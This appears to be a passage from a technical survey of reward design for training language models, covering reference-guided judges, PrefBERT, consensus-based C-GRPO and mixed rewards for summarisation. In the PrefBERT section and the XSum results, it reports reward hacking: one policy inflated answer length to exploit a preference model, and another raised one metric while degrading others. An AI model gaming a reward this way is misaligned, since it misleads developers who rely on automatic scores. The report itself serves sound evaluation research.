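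The summarisation result is weaker evidence about human judgement than it seems. The human labels came from the 2020 Reddit dataset, which contains summaries by much older models and by Reddit users, so the two conditions differ in text quality as well as in who judged the texts. The evaluation also relied on a language model, which may favour the style of other language models. On 50 summary comparisons, the model agreed with two of the paper's authors 78% and 66% of the time, while they agreed with each other only 60% of the time.

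Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and more data sometimes made results worse. On general requests, the Olmo model's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget rose to $1,000, and the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that examples from a single small generator and a single judge add less and less new information.

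Human data isn't always good either. One of the human datasets took its preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, which also reflect humour and visibility. Training on it made all three models worse. Training on another, whose annotators followed written guidelines, steadily improved them.

### Judges that read a reference

A reference can help a judge without requiring the policy to match its wording. Shi and colleagues gave language-model judges a reference written by GPT-4o and told them how to use it, for example by checking facts against it and discouraging material it doesn't contain. They tested 11 open models on five datasets in which people had chosen the better of two outputs.

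| Judge's instructions | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| No reference, earlier prompt | 72.3% |
| No reference, Shi and colleagues' prompt | 73.7% |
| Reference added to the earlier prompt | 74.0% |
| Choose the output more like the reference | 77.7% |
| Use the reference to check quality and facts | 79.1% |

The headline gain of 6.8 points is the difference between the first and last rows. Part of it comes from better instructions in general, and the gain over Shi and colleagues' own reference-free prompt is 5.4 points. Simply adding a reference to the earlier prompt improved the result by only 1.7 points.

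Weak judges benefited most from references. With the new prompts, a reference raised Mistral 7B from 61.2% to 69.6%, but Llama 3.1 70B only from 85.6% to 85.9%, and Qwen2.5 14B did slightly worse with one. This fits the idea that the reference supplies knowledge the judge lacks. Since GPT-4o was stronger than all 11 judges, the experiment doesn't show whether a judge would gain from references no better than its own answers. In a smaller test, human-edited references also helped frontier models on deliberately misleading examples.

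Shi and colleagues then used the method in training, with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model of 7 billion:

1. The model learned to copy DeepSeek-V3's answers to the 60,000 prompts.
2. It wrote five new answers to each prompt and compared all ten pairs itself, with DeepSeek-V3's answer as a guide.
3. The best and worst of the five became a training pair for DPO.

The second step took 600,000 comparisons. At the $0.0006 per comparison that Banerjee and colleagues paid, these would cost about $360, nine times as much as the references. The judges here were smaller, so the true cost was probably lower.

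The table compares this with other ways of choosing the best and worst answers. In the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard benchmarks, a GPT-4 model compares answers with those of another GPT-4 model.

| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying references only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then DPO, chosen by ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
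| Then DPO, chosen by BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Then DPO, chosen by a preference model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |
| Then DPO, model judges without reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then DPO, model judges with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

Giving the judge a reference added between 2.3 and 5.6 points, though the smallest gain, on Arena-Hard with Qwen, is within the margin of error. With a reference, a model judging itself roughly matched a preference model trained on a large set of preference labels. But most of the improvement over copying did not depend on showing the judge a reference. Every row also includes the first stage, so none of these policies was trained entirely without references.

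References from a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, lowered the Llama policy's AlpacaEval score from 73.1 to 44.4 but barely changed its Arena-Hard score (58.7 and 58.3). Only the AlpacaEval result suggests that the model writing the references limits how well the policy can perform. The benchmarks may differ in how much they reward the style of the stronger model, which the policy copies in the first stage.

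The benefit of a reference also depended on the task. It was large for both models on code and mathematics. On creative requests, it was considerable for Llama but smaller for Qwen.

### PrefBERT against a reference-free preference model

Running a large judge on every sample takes a lot of compute, so in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a small one, PrefBERT, with 150 million parameters. It takes the reference and the output, but not the prompt, and predicts a quality rating, rescaled from 0 to 1. They trained it on 19,000 answers rated from 1 to 5.

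Li and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, comparing PrefBERT as the reward with ROUGE-L, BERTScore and GRM-Llama-3B, a reference-free preference model about 20 times PrefBERT's size. The prompts came from ELI5 (questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations), LongForm (requests that a model wrote to fit existing documents) and Alpaca (requests with model-written answers). GPT-4 rated the trained models' answers from 1 to 5, and so did four of the paper's authors, who didn't know which model had written each answer.

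| Training | GPT-4's rating | Human rating, ELI5 | Human rating, LongForm | Human rating, Alpaca | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.31 | 3.30 | 3.20 | 194 |
| Copying references | 2.59 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.40 | 146 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.40 | 2.90 | 3.30 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 2.95 | 3.30 | 3.30 | 180 |
| Reference-free preference model | 3.99 | 2.30 | 2.50 | 2.75 | 710 |
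| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.55 | 3.60 | 3.50 | 258 |

GPT-4 rated the PrefBERT policy and the reference-free policy almost equally, but the human raters put the reference-free policy well below the untrained model. They found its answers, which averaged 710 words, far too wordy. Its reward had risen with length until the answers reached the maximum of 1,024 tokens by step 60. This reward hacking also added ten hours to training because the answers were longer. A developer who relied on GPT-4's ratings would have missed the problem, even though GPT-4's instructions listed conciseness as a criterion.

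The size of PrefBERT's advantage is less certain. The paper gives it an overall human rating of 3.36, which can't be the average of its ratings on the three datasets because it is lower than all of them. The raters also ranked answers from seven models, and a Bradley–Terry model converted the rankings into shares totaling 100%. PrefBERT got 17.4%, ROUGE-L 17.1%, the reference-free model 14.8% and the untrained model 12.6%. By this measure, PrefBERT was barely better than ROUGE-L, and training with the reference-free reward helped a little.

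The experiment does not isolate the effect of the reference, because PrefBERT and GRM-Llama-3B also differ in size and training data. A length limit or penalty might have made the reference-free reward work.

Training the policy to copy the references made it worse, but training it on PrefBERT scores that used the same references made it better. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to the casual and sometimes wrong answers in sources such as ELI5. A policy that copies such an answer learns its faults directly. In GRPO, the reference only affects which of the policy's own answers become more likely, so a mediocre reference can still be useful.

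### Outputs as references for one another

A policy's own samples can also take the place of references. *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* introduces C-GRPO, which scores each output by its average similarity to the whole group:

$$R(y_i) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} u(y_i, y_j)$$

Here $u$ is a similarity score, in this case BLEURT, and $G$ is the number of outputs. The idea comes from minimum Bayes risk decoding, which samples many outputs at inference time and returns the one most similar to the rest. With 32 samples, that takes 1,024 comparisons per input. C-GRPO makes the comparisons during training, so the finished model has to write only one output.

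Suppose the policy writes eight summaries of the harbour vote, and six correctly say that the council rejected the plan while two say that it approved it. Let two summaries have a similarity of 0.8 if they agree and 0.4 if they don't, and count each summary's similarity to itself as 1. The six true summaries then score 0.725 and the two false ones 0.525, so training makes the true summaries more likely. Rewarding consensus can therefore remove a policy's occasional mistakes, but it strengthens the mistakes the policy usually makes, as it would here if six of the eight summaries had been false.

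The researchers trained a Llama and a Mistral model to translate English into Japanese, Chinese and German. The table shows scores from COMET, which wasn't part of the reward, averaged over the six combinations of model and language.

| Training | Uses references | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | 0.616 |
| Random reward | no | 0.638 |
| Model rates its own outputs | no | 0.714 |
| C-GRPO | no | 0.719 |
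| C-GRPO, Dr. GRPO version | no | 0.748 |
| Supervised training | yes | 0.736 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by BLEURT | yes | 0.757 |
| GRPO, BLEURT against the reference | yes | 0.787 |

With the same optimiser, rewarding consensus achieved 60% of the gain from comparing outputs with human references. The Dr. GRPO version, which skips the division by the standard deviation, reached 77% and beat supervised training on the references. Letting the model rate its own outputs did about as well as plain C-GRPO with one judging prompt, but with another its average score fell from about 0.71 to about 0.46, well below the untrained model's.

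On XSum, C-GRPO raised the Llama model's ROUGE-L from 0.361 to 0.419, and GRPO with references raised it to 0.478. Since most XSum references contain details missing from the article, greater similarity to them isn't clearly an improvement. References also didn't prevent reward hacking in the Mistral model. When it was rewarded for BLEURT against the reference, its BLEURT rose from 0.641 to 0.726 but its ROUGE-L fell from 0.230 to 0.167. All these results come from automatic metrics, not human ratings.

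On one A100 processor, training with C-GRPO took about five hours including evaluation, while minimum Bayes risk decoding took about two hours for every 500 articles. Training therefore saves time only if people use the model on more than roughly 1,300 articles.

### References and judged principles in one reward

Mei, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Overlap Metrics*, combined reference-based and reference-free scores to train a model that summarises conversations. A stronger model first supplied examples of step-by-step reasoning for supervised training. GRPO followed, with four sub-rewards:

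| Sub-reward | Weight | Uses a reference |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 1 | yes |
| Average of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L | 0.5 | yes |
| Closeness to the reference's length | 0.3 | yes |
| Judged principles | 1 | no |

The last one comes from a model that scores coverage of key information (40%), understanding of what speakers imply (30%), faithfulness (20%) and conciseness (10%).

Mei and colleagues tested the three reference-based parts on Chinese customer-service conversations, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

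| Training | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 44.05 | 77.29 |
| BERTScore | 42.35 | 83.42 |
| BERTScore and ROUGE | 49.75 | 83.50 |
| BERTScore, ROUGE and length | 50.05 | 83.58 |

Training with BERTScore as the only reward made the summaries closer to the references in meaning but lowered word overlap. Adding ROUGE raised the overlap by 7.4 points, and the length reward made little difference. The policy was trained to raise these same metrics, so they don't show whether the summaries got better.

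The test of the judged principles used SAMSum, a set of short English chats. A separate program split each summary into claims and checked them against the chat, and a 72-billion-parameter preference model scored the summaries. The Qwen3 policy produced its summaries either directly or after writing out its reasoning.

| Summaries | ROUGE-L | Supported claims | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
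| Human references | – | 75.5% | 0.497 |
| No reasoning, without principles | 45.86 | 66.6% | 0.444 |
| No reasoning, with principles | 44.73 | 79.6% | 0.556 |
| Reasoning, without principles | 47.58 | 68.5% | 0.488 |
| Reasoning, with principles | 46.43 | 83.5% | 0.668 |

Without the principles, the policy's summaries were less faithful than the references it was trained to imitate. Adding the principles raised the share of supported claims by 13 to 15 points and lowered ROUGE-L by only about one point. This effect is large for a criterion with a fifth of one sub-reward's weight, though the criterion on implied meaning also penalizes fabrication.

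The checker marked a quarter of the claims in the human references as unsupported, though some of these may be reasonable inferences. XSum's references have the same weakness. No human readers compared the summaries, so the preference gain rests on one model's scores. Mei and colleagues also didn't train a version on the principles alone, which would have shown whether the three reference-based parts were worth including.
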